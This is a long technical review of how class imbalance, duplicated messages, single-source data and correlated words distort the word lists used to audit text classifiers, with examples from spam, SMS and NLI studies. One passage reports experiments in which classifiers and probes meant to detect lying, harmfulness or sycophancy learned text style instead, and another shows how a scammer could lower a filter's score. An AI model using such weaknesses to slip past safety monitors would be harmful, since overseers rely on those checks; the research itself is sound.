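Most experiments on class ratio and attributions use tables of numbers, not text. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, used British general-practice records of 8,412 lung cancer patients and about 1.39 million other patients. They trained three kinds of classifier (gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network) on sets of equal size in which the share of cancer patients ranged from 50% to 0.6%. For 100 test patients, they compared the ten features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for each classifier with those for the classifier trained on balanced data.

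Agreement fell as the imbalance grew. At the original 0.6%, fewer than 10% of the top features held the same position in both lists, for every classifier and both methods. Two random orderings of the same ten features would average 10%. The lists for cancer patients and for other patients deteriorated about equally.

These results probably overstate how much the classifiers changed in the way they combine features. The SHAP values were measured in probabilities, which shrink when a class is rare, even if the classifier still combines the features in the same way. In one cancer patient, the SHAP value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05, and LIME's coefficient for age fell from 0.15 to 0.01. A lower starting value alone could cause falls of this size and some changes in the ranking. Rai and colleagues also don't report how well two classifiers trained on different balanced samples would agree,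 so readers can't tell how much disagreement is normal.

Another problem is that the training sets were all the same size, so the number of cancer patients fell along with their share. Two of the three classifiers also became less accurate at high imbalance, which explains part of the result. But the random forest's lists changed too, even though its AUC stayed high at every ratio.

In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) measured how much attributions vary between samples with the same class ratio, a baseline missing from the medical study. They used four public datasets of loan applicants and set the share of defaulters in the training data at eight levels from 1% to 30%. At each level they drew 25 training sets, trained several kinds of classifier on each, and computed LIME and SHAP values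 for the same 300 test applicants.

The attributions varied more from one training set to the next as defaulters became rarer, especially at default rates of 1% and 3%. The rankings mostly followed the same pattern, although on two datasets the SHAP rankings didn't become steadily less stable as imbalance increased.

Here too the training sets had a fixed size, so a more extreme ratio also meant fewer defaulters. The smallest dataset had 1,000 applicants, so a training set with 1% defaulters contained at most ten of them. At 30%, every training set contained all the available defaulters, so the 25 sets overlapped heavily and were bound to give similar attributions. The experiment is good evidence that lists based on a few rare cases are unstable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of cases.

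The most dramatic figures come from a synthetic test in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint whose main result is a theorem about correlated features. They generated ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. They trained 30 models at each class ratio and counted the pairs of features within a group whose order was unstable across models.

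| Class ratio | Unstable pairs, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 |
| 1:3 | 19 |
| 1:5 | 20 |
| 1:10 | 20 |
| 1:20 | 20 |

The count reaches its maximum at 1:5, so the test can't show whether more extreme ratios are worse. Few pairs of words are as closely correlated as the test's synthetic features. In a separate test on 20 Newsgroups that didn't vary the class ratio, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models and found only two word pairs whose order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. The least stable pair was "eternal" and "hell", with a correlation of 0.37. Header words such as "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" would match the synthetic features more closely.

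*Improving Requirements Classification with SMOTE-Tomek Preprocessing* (Or, 2025) compares the three largest word weights for each class in a logistic regression trained on TF-IDF values, first on the original data and then after adding synthetic examples to the small classes. The data were 969 software requirements in 12 classes, which ranged in size from 12 to 444 requirements. On the original data, the strongest word for performance requirements had a weight of nearly 30. After resampling, most of the top weights were between 4 and 10.

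Or suggests that the original model relied on a few isolated words in the small classes, but calls the comparison purely descriptive. The direction of the change is surprising because, with a fixed L2 penalty, extra examples of a small class should allow its weights to grow. The two models may have had different penalties, since the paper mentions tuning the penalty but doesn't say which setting produced which weights. Its figures therefore can't establish that imbalance inflates word weights.

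### Comparing the remedies

Class weights make each error on a message from the rare class count more during training. In the one-word example with λ = 10, counting every scam 20 times raises the weight of "prize" from 0.80 to 1.85, its value with equal classes. It also raises the weight of a word found in a single scam from 0.09 to 0.67. Class weights therefore help real cues overcome the penalty but strengthen accidental ones proportionally more, because each scam counts as 20 independent messages.

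Ballegeer and colleagues mainly compared standard classifiers with ones that weighted each applicant's errors by the money at stake. The weighted classifiers' attributions were less stable at every default rate. This weighting is loosely related to class weights, which treat all members of a class alike and so may not have the same effect.

Downsampling discards ordinary messages until the classes are equal. With 50 messages in each class, and assuming the remaining ordinary messages contain each word at its average rate, the z-statistics are +2.9 for "prize", +2.2 for "free" and −2.7 for "meeting". The scam cues no longer look much stronger than the ordinary ones, which suggests the imbalance caused most of the original difference. None of the three words reaches 5 any more, because 50 messages per class are enough to establish only the strongest cues.

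A single draw isn't enough, because about 60% of draws would contain no ordinary message with "prize", making the word look like a perfect cue. The auditor should repeat the draw at least 100 times, average the scores, and record how often each word makes the list. All the draws share the same 50 scams, so the variation between them still understates the uncertainty. Balancing can also make attributions less stable, as Ballegeer and colleagues found on the largest credit dataset when they raised the share of defaulters from 6.7% to 25% or more.

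Creating synthetic examples avoids throwing data away. SMOTE, the method behind Or's resampling, picks a rare message, finds a similar one in the same class, and creates a point on the line between their word values. Or combined it with a cleaning step that removes common-class messages right next to rare ones.

Resampling can improve accuracy. The accuracy of Or's logistic regression rose from 59.9% to 76.2% on requirements left out of the resampling. A linear support vector machine was 71.1% accurate without resampling and gained only three points, so part of logistic regression's larger gain may have come from overcoming the penalty.

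SMOTE can't add a word that none of the rare messages contain, and it produces mixtures of word values that nobody could read as messages. Auditors should never compute z-statistics on resampled data. Copying each of the 50 scams 20 times, for example, would change the z for "meeting" from −2.7 to −12.2, as if 1,000 real scams had all lacked the word.

All three methods change the training data, so they produce a new classifier. If the audit concerns a filter already in use, a list from a rebalanced version is useful for comparison but doesn't describe that filter. Rebalancing also inflates the estimated probability of the rare class, as Rai and colleagues point out, unless the builder corrects the starting value afterwards.

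An auditor can put an interval around each word's rank to show how far to trust the original list without changing it. The auditor draws 50 scams and 1,000 ordinary messages at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, then retrains the classifier and records each word's rank. After several hundred rounds, the middle 95% of a word's ranks form its interval. A word found in only one scam will be missing from the drawn scams in 36% of rounds, so its interval will run from near the top of the list to far down it. "Prize", which appears in ten scams, will almost never be missing. Repeated training takes a lot of computing for a neural classifier, but an auditor who skips it may not notice that a small class has no reliable list, as happened with Rönnqvist and colleagues' spoken texts.

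Averaging attributions over retrained models removes the randomness of training. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, which they say brings the rate of order flips below 1%. But if all 25 models learn from the same 50 scams, the average still depends on which scams the collectors happened to find. Ballegeer and colleagues also mention S-LIME and RankSHAP, which use statistical tests to stabilise LIME and SHAP. These tests address the random sampling inside the attribution method, so they can't make up for a lack of scams either.

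The random-split check for noise also works with unequal classes if the auditor labels 50 random ordinary messages as scams and ranks the words that separate them from the other 950. The auditor repeats this several times, and real scam words should score higher than the top words on these lists. "Prize" would fail this check by log ratio, because a word found in one of the 50 messages and none of the other 950 scores +3.60. It would probably pass by z-statistic, because such a word scores only 4.4 and "prize" scores 9.5.

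## How repeated and single-source messages distort the lists

Two classes of the same size can contain very different amounts of information. Message variety is the number of distinct messages in a class, after accounting for copies, templates and common sources. A set of 1,000 scams could be 1,000 separate attempts at fraud, or one text that 1,000 people received and reported. In the second case, a word list made from the set would mostly describe that one text.

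### Four kinds of low variety

Exact copies are the easiest to find. Ling-Spam, a test collection introduced in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, excludes duplicate spam received on the same day but includes copies that arrived a day later.

Templates produce messages that differ in a few places. Mosquera, Aouad and colleagues (2014), in *On Detecting Messaging Abuse in Short Text Messages*, found that spammers on a US phone network randomised the wording of their campaigns to get past filters. One message read "Andrea, this is what worked for his" and another read "Ashley, thats what works for you", each with a link.

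A class can also contain many different messages from only a few people. Their names and favourite phrases then look like properties of the class, which is how "keith" got onto the atheism lists. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review, describes a Nigerian collection of 5,240 text messages from only 20 volunteers.

Finally, a whole class may come from one source. All 2,412 legitimate messages in Ling-Spam came from a mailing list for linguists, and all 481 spam messages came from one researcher's inbox, so a filter could do well by recognising linguistics terms. According to the Ling-Spam paper, the list is more specialised than most people's mail, but it also carried job adverts, software announcements and angry replies. A class that a language model wrote from a single prompt has the same problem, because every message shares the patterns that prompt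 produces.

### Why a repetitive class gets the stronger list

Suppose a collection has 1,000 scams and 1,000 ordinary messages. The scams are 200 copies each of five templates, and each template has one distinctive word. The ordinary messages are all different. Each contains three of 100 topic words, and each topic word appears in 30 messages. None of the distinctive words or topic words appears in the other class.

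| | Scam words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Messages containing each word | 200 | 30 |
| Naive Bayes log ratio | +5.30 | −3.43 |
| z-statistic | +14.1 | −5.5 |
| Share of the class covered by five words | 100% | at most 15% |

The two lists look very different, even though the classes are equal in size and the formulas treat them alike. An auditor would probably conclude that the classifier identifies scams by five crude cues and has learned only a vague pattern for ordinary mail. That may fairly describe a classifier trained on these messages, but a different learning method would find the same five words, so the builder needs more varied scam messages.

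### One message copied 400 times

In another set of 1,000 scams, 400 are copies of one message containing "valued", as in "valued customer". The word also occurs in 5 other scams and in 20 of 1,000 ordinary messages. Its naive Bayes log ratio is

ln(406/1,002) − ln(21/1,002) = +2.96.

Merging the copies leaves 601 scams, of which six contain the word:

ln(7/603) − ln(21/1,002) = −0.59.

The z-statistic falls from +18.7 to −1.5.

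The first log ratio is the weight that a naive Bayes filter trained on the copies would use, so it belongs in an audit of that filter. The second better describes what distinguishes scams from ordinary mail. Outside one campaign, "valued" is slightly more common in ordinary messages than in scams. The high weight is useful while the campaign lasts, but afterwards it mainly raises the scam scores of polite messages from banks.

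The copies also make the counts less reliable than they seem. The formula for the effective number of words works for messages too, with the number of copies of each text in place of the word contributions:

1,000² / (400² + 600 × 1²) = 6.2.

Of these 1,000 scam messages, 400 are copies of one text from a single campaign. If every copy counts, that campaign alone can change the estimate of a word's frequency by 40 percentage points, and the estimate is about as reliable as one from six independently chosen messages. Merging the copies leaves 601 texts to estimate from.

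### Merging, counting and splitting

An auditor can merge near-copies by converting all messages to lower case, replacing numbers, links and names with placeholders, and comparing the words of each pair. A simple measure of similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both messages divided by the number that appear in either. The auditor then groups messages whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and keeps one from each group.

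A threshold low enough to catch templates would also merge some ordinary messages. Even with a placeholder for the names, the "Andrea" and "Ashley" messages share only 4 of 11 words (36%). "Call me when you get home" and "call me when you get there" share 5 of 7 (71%), although two people could easily have written them independently. The auditor should read some of the merged groups and make the list at two or three thresholds. Both classes should be merged in the same way, since merging only the scams would introduce a new difference between them.

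Merging doesn't help when one person writes many different messages, but the auditor can count authors instead of posts. Suppose two discussion groups each have 1,000 posts by 200 authors. In one group, "cheerio" appears in 60 posts by a single author, and "soul" in 60 posts by 45 authors. Neither word occurs in the other group. Counting posts gives both words a log ratio of +4.11, while counting authors lowers "cheerio" to +0.69 and "soul" only to +3.83.

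Counting the authors who use a word can still fail to show that it comes from quoted text, such as Keith Schneider's "caltech" address. If ten people quote the same post in their replies, a word in its address line appears under ten authors but in only one thread. Thread counts can also mislead, because a prolific author may post in many threads, so it is safest to record both counts for each word.

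The auditor should also keep all copies of a message, or all messages from one author, on the same side of the split between training and test data. If 400 of 1,000 scams are copies of one message, a random split that holds out a fifth for testing puts about 80 copies among the 200 test scams. A filter that catches every copy and 70% of the other scams would appear to catch 82%. That figure holds for future scams only if the same campaign makes up the same share of them.

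### The SMS Spam Collection

The SMS Spam Collection is a standard test set for text-message filters. Its readme, *SMS Spam Collection v.1*, lists 4,827 legitimate messages (86.6%) and 747 spam messages (13.4%), a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. They came from four places:

| Source | Legitimate | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore collection, mostly from students | 3,375 | 0 |
| A PhD thesis | 450 | 0 |
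| Grumbletext, a British complaints forum | 0 | 425 |
| An earlier SMS spam collection | 1,002 | 322 |

At least 70% of the legitimate messages are from Singapore, and at least 57% of the spam is from a British forum. The readme's examples of legitimate messages include "Ok lar... Joking wif u oni...", which is Singapore English. "Lar" and "lor" are good evidence of a legitimate message in this collection but would be little use to a filter for British phones. Spam messages are also about twice as long, averaging 139 characters against 71 according to the 2026 review, so a typical spam message has more chances to contain a listed word.

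Mosquera and colleagues describe the public SMS collections as all built from the Singapore messages and Grumbletext. Training on the three single-class sources and testing on the earlier collection, which has both classes, would therefore be a weaker test than it looks.

Reusing the same sources could also have put the same messages into the collection more than once. Gomez Hidalgo, Almeida and colleagues, who include the collection's creators, examined this problem in *On the Validity of a New SMS Spam Collection* (2012) and concluded that the way the collection was built did not lead to near-duplicates. This is reassuring about merging the sources, but it doesn't show that the spam is varied, because a single source can contain many messages from one template.

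By contrast, Mosquera and colleagues remark that fewer than 2,500 messages remain in the public SMS collections after removing duplicates, which would be less than half the size of this collection alone. They don't explain how they identified duplicates, so the two papers may have defined them very differently. The whole file is under half a megabyte, so an auditor can count near-copies at several thresholds in a few minutes instead of relying on either claim.

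*Clues in Tweets* (2022) calls the collection outdated and notes that Grumbletext closed in 2012. It recovered 21,918 newer spam messages, 9,149 of them in English, from screenshots that people posted on Twitter between 2018 and 2021. Testing a filter trained on the old spam against these messages could show whether it still catches newer campaigns. Adding them to the training data without also updating the legitimate messages would create another problem, because many spam messages would then be more than a decade newer than many legitimate ones.

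### Classes from different sources

Mosquera and colleagues' data have a similar weakness. They collected 300,000 different spam messages from a phone operator but only 100,000 legitimate ones, so they added 200,000 tweets, with hashtags and user names removed, to the legitimate class. Their filter wrongly flagged only 0.02% of legitimate messages, but two thirds of the legitimate messages were tweets, and they report no separate figure for text messages. The filter may have partly learned to tell tweets from text messages.

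*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how much a simple classifier can learn from such differences. Membership inference means working out whether a text was in a model's training data. To test a method, researchers need texts that were in the data (members) and texts that weren't (non-members). They rarely have both from the same source, so they usually collect the non-members separately.

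Das and colleagues trained "blind" classifiers that did not use the model whose training data was in question. The classifiers used only dates, words, or short sequences of words or characters, and beat the best published result on all eight collections tested. The table shows five of these collections. "Found at 5%" means the share of members found when 5% of non-members are wrongly flagged.

| Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
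|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 or later | Found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Old books added to Project Gutenberg before February 2019 | Books of similar age added later | Found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| English image captions | Captions translated into English | Found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
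| Research preprints from February 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | Found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some cues would mislead anyone reading a word list. The March 2023 preprints were about 25 times as likely as the February ones to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, so the term indicates the date here, even though it looks like a topic word. In the Gutenberg books, the preface had changed over time, and a link that once ended in ".htm" later ended in ".html". A blind classifier that used only the text of the books, without the formatting, still found 16.6% of members at the same false-alarm rate.

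The caption collection was meant to exclude such differences. Its images were filtered in the same way for both classes, and its captions were chosen to be hard for a trained classifier to tell apart on average. The blind classifier still succeeded by using rare characters, such as a non-breaking space that appeared in 0.3% of members and no non-members. Together, these characters identified almost 9% of the members, but each was too rare to appear on a list sorted by coverage.

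When Das and colleagues split the book collection so that all of each author's books were on the same side, the AUC fell from 91.4% to 80.3%. Character names and other marks of individual authors explain part of the original result, but the classifier still did far better than guessing. Splitting by author doesn't remove the difference in dates, since all the non-members were recent books.

The published methods may have used the same cues, but these results don't show that they did. On three of the eight collections, the blind classifier's lead was less than one percentage point. It also learned from labelled examples of both classes, unlike a method that only sets a threshold on the model's loss. The approach is still an easy and convincing check on the data. An auditor can train a small classifier on features that shouldn't matter, such as length, punctuation, dates and spelling. If it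 does much better than guessing, the audited classifier could have learned the same differences. Matched pairs, which are two messages that differ only in the property the classifier is meant to detect, avoid most of these differences.

### Which difference a classifier learns

If all the harmful prompts in a collection come from one generator and all the harmless ones from another, the generator's style predicts the label as well as harmfulness does. Experiments in 2026, run partly by an automated research scaffold developed at Redwood Research, tested which feature a classifier learns when two predict the label equally well. In one, a language model trained to separate Spanish code from English prose was tested on Spanish prose and English code. It sorted them by language.

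The researchers studied 37 features, including language, formality, lying, harmfulness and the presence of a planted word, which made 663 usable pairs. They trained each pair both ways round, so that Spanish went with code in one run and with prose in another, for a total of 1,326 contests. A language model wrote the passages, and both classes covered the same topics. The researchers compared probes with fine-tuning, which changes the whole model. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model.

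The result of each contest was the classifier's average log-odds toward one feature on the two combinations missing from its training data. The authors then gave every feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

result of A against B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

The strengths work like chess ratings. Strengths fitted on all but one pair predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% of the time for probes.

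Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest, though harmfulness became stronger relative to other features in a model with 27 billion parameters. This is a problem for anyone who generates one class with a single prompt, because the style of the generated text may well be easier to learn than the property they care about.

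Fine-tuned classifiers were easier to correct than probes. Naming the intended feature in the instructions usually moved fine-tuned models toward it but hardly affected probes. Making the losing feature more extreme, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, moved fine-tuned models by 3.7 log-odds on average and probes by 0.22.

Adding examples that break the link between the features also helped. With one of the two missing combinations added to the training data, the classifier handled the other correctly in 69% of cases. The method failed systematically when the unwanted feature was stronger by more than about 12.7. Its success depended on the number of such examples rather than their share of the data, so a builder with a large collection may not need proportionally more of them.

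The researchers rate their work as slightly less rigorous than a halfway update from MATS, a research training programme, and they didn't review the code in detail. They think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. Their main worry is the process that generated the passages. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. The main experiments also made the two features match perfectly, which is rarer in real collections than a strong but imperfect link.

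### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Repeated messages affect some learning methods more than others. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, so it models how probable a message is within each class. Logistic regression is discriminative, so it models only the probability of the class given the message.

Suppose the message with 400 copies contains ten words that occur nowhere else. Naive Bayes gives each of them a log ratio of ln 401, or +5.99, so together they add 59.9 to the score. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty of λ = 10 and a starting value of zero gives each word only 0.45, for a total of 4.5. A score of 4.5 already means a scam probability of 99%, so larger weights would hardly reduce the errors. If the message had only one such word, its weight would be 2.65. A template can fill the top of a naive Bayes list but go unnoticed on a logistic regression list, because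 logistic regression spreads its influence over many modest weights.

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found that generative classifiers were more likely than discriminative ones to learn a shortcut when it was strong and easy to use. Some researchers have argued that generative classifiers are less likely to learn shortcuts. The paper's measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the classifier handles worst.

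The best-controlled test used artificial data with one genuine feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and some noise. The two networks were almost the same size, with 17,410 parameters for the discriminative one and 18,440 for the generative one. The discriminative network had better overall and worst-group accuracy with small, medium and large amounts of data. A generative model has to account for everything in its input, including the parts unrelated to the label. Adding more noise features reduced the generative network to nearly random guessing but had little effect on the discriminative one.

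The evidence from text is weaker. In one test, Kasa and colleagues rewrote most positive film reviews in youth slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. When the styles matched the labels 90% of the time, worst-group accuracy was about 0.27 for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2. They report an overall accuracy of about 0.90 for both, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the test reviews had random styles. With random styles, each of the four style-label groups would be about a quarter of the test set, so a classifier that failed completely on one group couldn't exceed an overall accuracy of about 0.75.

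The other test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the identity groups they mention. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The third classifier learned to predict each comment's text followed by its label, but predicted only the label when classifying.

| Classifier | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 0.381 | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.448 |
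| GPT-2, fully generative | 0.000 | 0.271 | 0.367 | 0.328 |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 0.038 | 0.529 | 0.540 | 0.406 |

The fully generative classifier was worst at every size. Its zero in the first column looks like a failure caused by class imbalance and probably has nothing to do with identity groups. If 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic, a classifier that called every comment non-toxic would get the same overall accuracy (0.886) and weighted F1 (0.833).

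BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pretraining, and Kasa and colleagues accept that the text results alone can't show that the generative approach is the cause. They didn't test naive Bayes or repeated messages, but their artificial experiment makes it reasonable to check for copies first when the audited classifier is generative.

### Crossing class size with repetition

Classes in real data often differ in both size and variety, and either difference can produce a short list of strong words for one class. An auditor can separate the two effects by retraining the classifier on four versions of the data.

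The auditor first merges near-copies in both classes, then draws 500 different ordinary messages, which stay the same in all four versions. Only the scams change:

| | Varied scams | Repetitive scams |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 500 different scams | 50 different scams, ten copies each |
| Unequal sizes | 50 different scams | 5 different scams, ten copies each |

The same 50 scams should appear in both places, and the five should come from them. The auditor retunes the penalty for each version, keeping copies together when splitting the data, and tests all four classifiers on the same set of different messages. As with downsampling, the auditor needs to repeat the whole procedure, ideally 100 times for a simple classifier.

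Naive Bayes log ratios illustrate the expected distortion. An accidental word occurs in only one distinct scam and in none of the 500 ordinary messages, while a genuine cue occurs in a fifth of the distinct scams and in 5 of the ordinary messages.

| Scams in the training data | Accidental word | Genuine cue |
|---|---|---|
| 500 different | +0.69 | +2.82 |
| 50 different, ten copies each | +2.40 | +2.82 |
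| 50 different | +2.96 | +2.87 |
| 5 different, ten copies each | +4.67 | +2.87 |

The genuine cue hardly changes, while the accidental word overtakes it in both unequal versions. The accidental word rises by 3.97 in total, with 1.70 due to the copies and 2.27 due to the smoothing bias toward the smaller class. In practice the genuine cue will also vary between draws, and a third of the time none of the five scams would contain it.

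The auditor then looks at which versions give scams a short list of strong words and a low effective number of words per message:

| Where the pattern appears | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All four versions | Scams really share a few words, or all come from one source | Test the words on edited messages and find scams from another source |
| Only the two repetitive versions | Copies or templates | Merge near-copies and retrain |
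| Only the two unequal versions | Class size | Check the smoothing and the penalty |
| All except the 500 different scams | Too few different scams | Collect more scams |
| None, although the original list had it | Something that merging or sampling removed | Compare the original list with one made after merging |

The results will rarely be this clear, but a pattern that is stronger in one column than the other is still some evidence about the cause. As with rebalancing, the four lists don't describe the classifier already in use.

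The version with 50 scams copied ten times resembles the result of random oversampling, a common remedy for class imbalance that repeats messages from the smaller class. Abdel-Jaber (2025) used it to balance a set of text messages in *Detecting spam and ham SMS messages using natural language processing*. Equalising the SMS Spam Collection this way would repeat each spam message about 6.5 times on average and add no new wording. Comparing the copied version with the one that has 50 uncopied scams shows how oversampling changes the list.

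The rerun can't detect a source effect, because all four versions draw on the same sources. To check for one in the SMS Spam Collection, an auditor would need legitimate messages from Britain and spam received in Singapore.

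## Testing whether the classifier really uses a suspicious word

Class size and repeated messages can make an odd word rank high. Even when the data are balanced and varied, the way a classifier divides its weight among words can have the same effect. To find out what a suspicious word does, an auditor has to edit messages and see how the score changes.

### Why a listed word can be innocent and an unlisted one guilty

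Words that always occur together share their weight in a logistic regression, as the ten distinctive words of the copied message did. Suppose a five-word footer appears in the same number of messages as "prize" in each class. Each footer word gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 1.85 for "prize", if the classes are the same size and each cue is fitted separately with the same L2 penalty (λ = 10). The whole footer adds 2.56 to the score, more than "prize" does, but an auditor who reads only the top of the list may miss it.

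A word unrelated to the class can also get a large weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A sensor that picks up only noise can get a large weight because subtracting its reading removes noise from another sensor's signal.

The same thing can happen with two words. Suppose half the messages in each class are newsletters with a footer that contains "free" once and "unsubscribe" once. Apart from the footers, "free" occurs once in 80% of scams and 20% of ordinary messages. "Unsubscribe" occurs in exactly half of each class, so its log ratio and z-statistic are both zero. Yet with enough data, a logistic regression without a penalty gives "free" a weight of +2.77 and "unsubscribe" a weight of −2.77. The two weights cancel in a newsletter footer, so only a "free"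 in the body of the message affects the score.

The classifier uses the word "unsubscribe", and retraining without it would lower accuracy from 80% to 65%. An auditor might infer from its negative weight that honest senders offer a way to unsubscribe, which is false in these data. The weight is harmless while all footers look alike, but a scammer could lower a message's score by adding "unsubscribe" without "free".

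Other words are on the list because their meaning fits the class. "Horrible", for example, belongs near the top of any list for negative reviews.

### Readers invent reasons for odd words

People are bad at telling whether an odd word is really predictive just by looking at it. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained logistic regressions on Amazon product reviews and picked out influential words that seem to indicate the wrong sentiment or none. They kept only words whose omission made the classifier significantly less accurate. "Problems" counted toward positive reviews because customers write "no more problems". "Fit" counted toward negative reviews of car products because people mention the fit mainly when it is bad. "Minutes" was positive for car products, which reviewers say take five minutes to install, and negative for pet products,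 which they say break within minutes.

They then asked 300 online participants about these words. Those who saw only the word guessed its direction correctly half the time, the same as chance. They guessed the direction correctly and also accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of their answers. The words were chosen to be difficult, so readers would do better on an ordinary list.

A pie chart of how often the word occurred in each class improved participants' judgements but didn't help them explain the word. Example reviews helped them explain it but not judge its direction. Participants did best when they saw the chart together with a set of common phrases containing the word, so an auditor should show both for every suspicious word.

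Qu and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as if they were influential. Participants made up reasons for those words too, so an auditor who can think of a good explanation for a word has learned very little about the classifier.

### Comparing similar sentences

Wang and Culotta (2020) proposed an early way to sort top words without relying on intuition in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They called a word genuine if it helps determine the label, and spurious if it only tends to appear with that label. For example, "Spielberg" had a high positive weight in film reviews because many of the director's films get good reviews, but the name itself isn't praise.

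For each sentence containing a top word, they took up to five words on either side and searched the data for the most similar context without that word. They scored the word by

effect = average of (label of the sentence − label of its match),

where a positive label is 1 and a negative one −1. A positive sentence with "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "it's rare to see a movie that", which suggests that "refreshing" is genuine. A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive one with "kevin" in place of "spielberg", which suggests that "spielberg" is spurious.

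Some sentences have no close match, so the average can be misleading. Wang and Culotta therefore labelled 113 to 264 top words by hand as genuine or spurious in each of four collections. They then trained a second classifier to predict those labels from the effect, the quality of the matches and the word's original weight. Its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. At 0.66, the classifier ranks a genuine word as more suspicious than a spurious one in about a third of pairs.

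The researchers then removed the most suspicious words from the sentiment classifiers. On sentences where a spurious word had pointed to the wrong label, the AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 points for Kindle reviews. It fell by about 20 points on sentences where the word had pointed to the right label. These sentences were more common in the test data, so overall performance fell, and a developer who checked only that would have rejected the change.

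This method compares the labels of existing sentences. It never gives the classifier a changed sentence, so for a neural classifier it can't show whether "Spielberg" affects the prediction.

It also assumes that people agree on which words are spurious. Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on about 96% of words. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) asked four machine-learning developers which rules extracted from classifiers were wrong reasons for a prediction. The developers agreed completely on the rules from one question-answering collection, but they agreed no more than expected by chance on those from one sentiment classifier, mainly because its rules were as short as "n't" for negative.

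### Editing messages without changing the label

A counterfactual edit is a minimal change that removes or adds a cue while leaving the correct label unchanged. If the classifier's prediction changes anyway, the cue probably influenced it. Unlike plain deletion, a good edit leaves a message that somebody could have written.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated such tests with two language models. Their main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI: entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. The procedure has six steps:

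1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. MNLI produced 625 candidates.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, GPT-4o repairs mistakes, and the procedure merges duplicates. This left 172 patterns.
3. The procedure looks for patterns associated with a label in 70% of the examples and repeats the test on the other 30%. The odds ratio, which is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it, must be at least 1.5 both times. The procedure keeps the ten best patterns.
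4. It takes examples in which the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds.
6. The procedure measures the shift, which is the probability of the associated label after the edit minus its probability before. It confirms a pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time.

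A full run cost less than $10 in language model fees. It confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a later model of the same design with more pretraining. The table shows five of the patterns. Its shifts appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift (points) | Confirmed on |
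|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "All" or "every" in one sentence, "no" or "never" in the other | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

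The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is poor evidence for it. Its average shift was almost as large as that of negation, which passed with 421 pairs. By the paper's calculation, a test with 27 pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect this size. A reliable test at the 1% level would need about 120 pairs, so this pattern is best described as "not confirmed".

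The difference between the two models is better evidence. Three patterns changed BERT's results by 7 to 10 points, while the same edited sentences hardly changed RoBERTa's. Two classifiers trained on the same data can therefore rely on different cues, and counting the words in that data would not reveal this.

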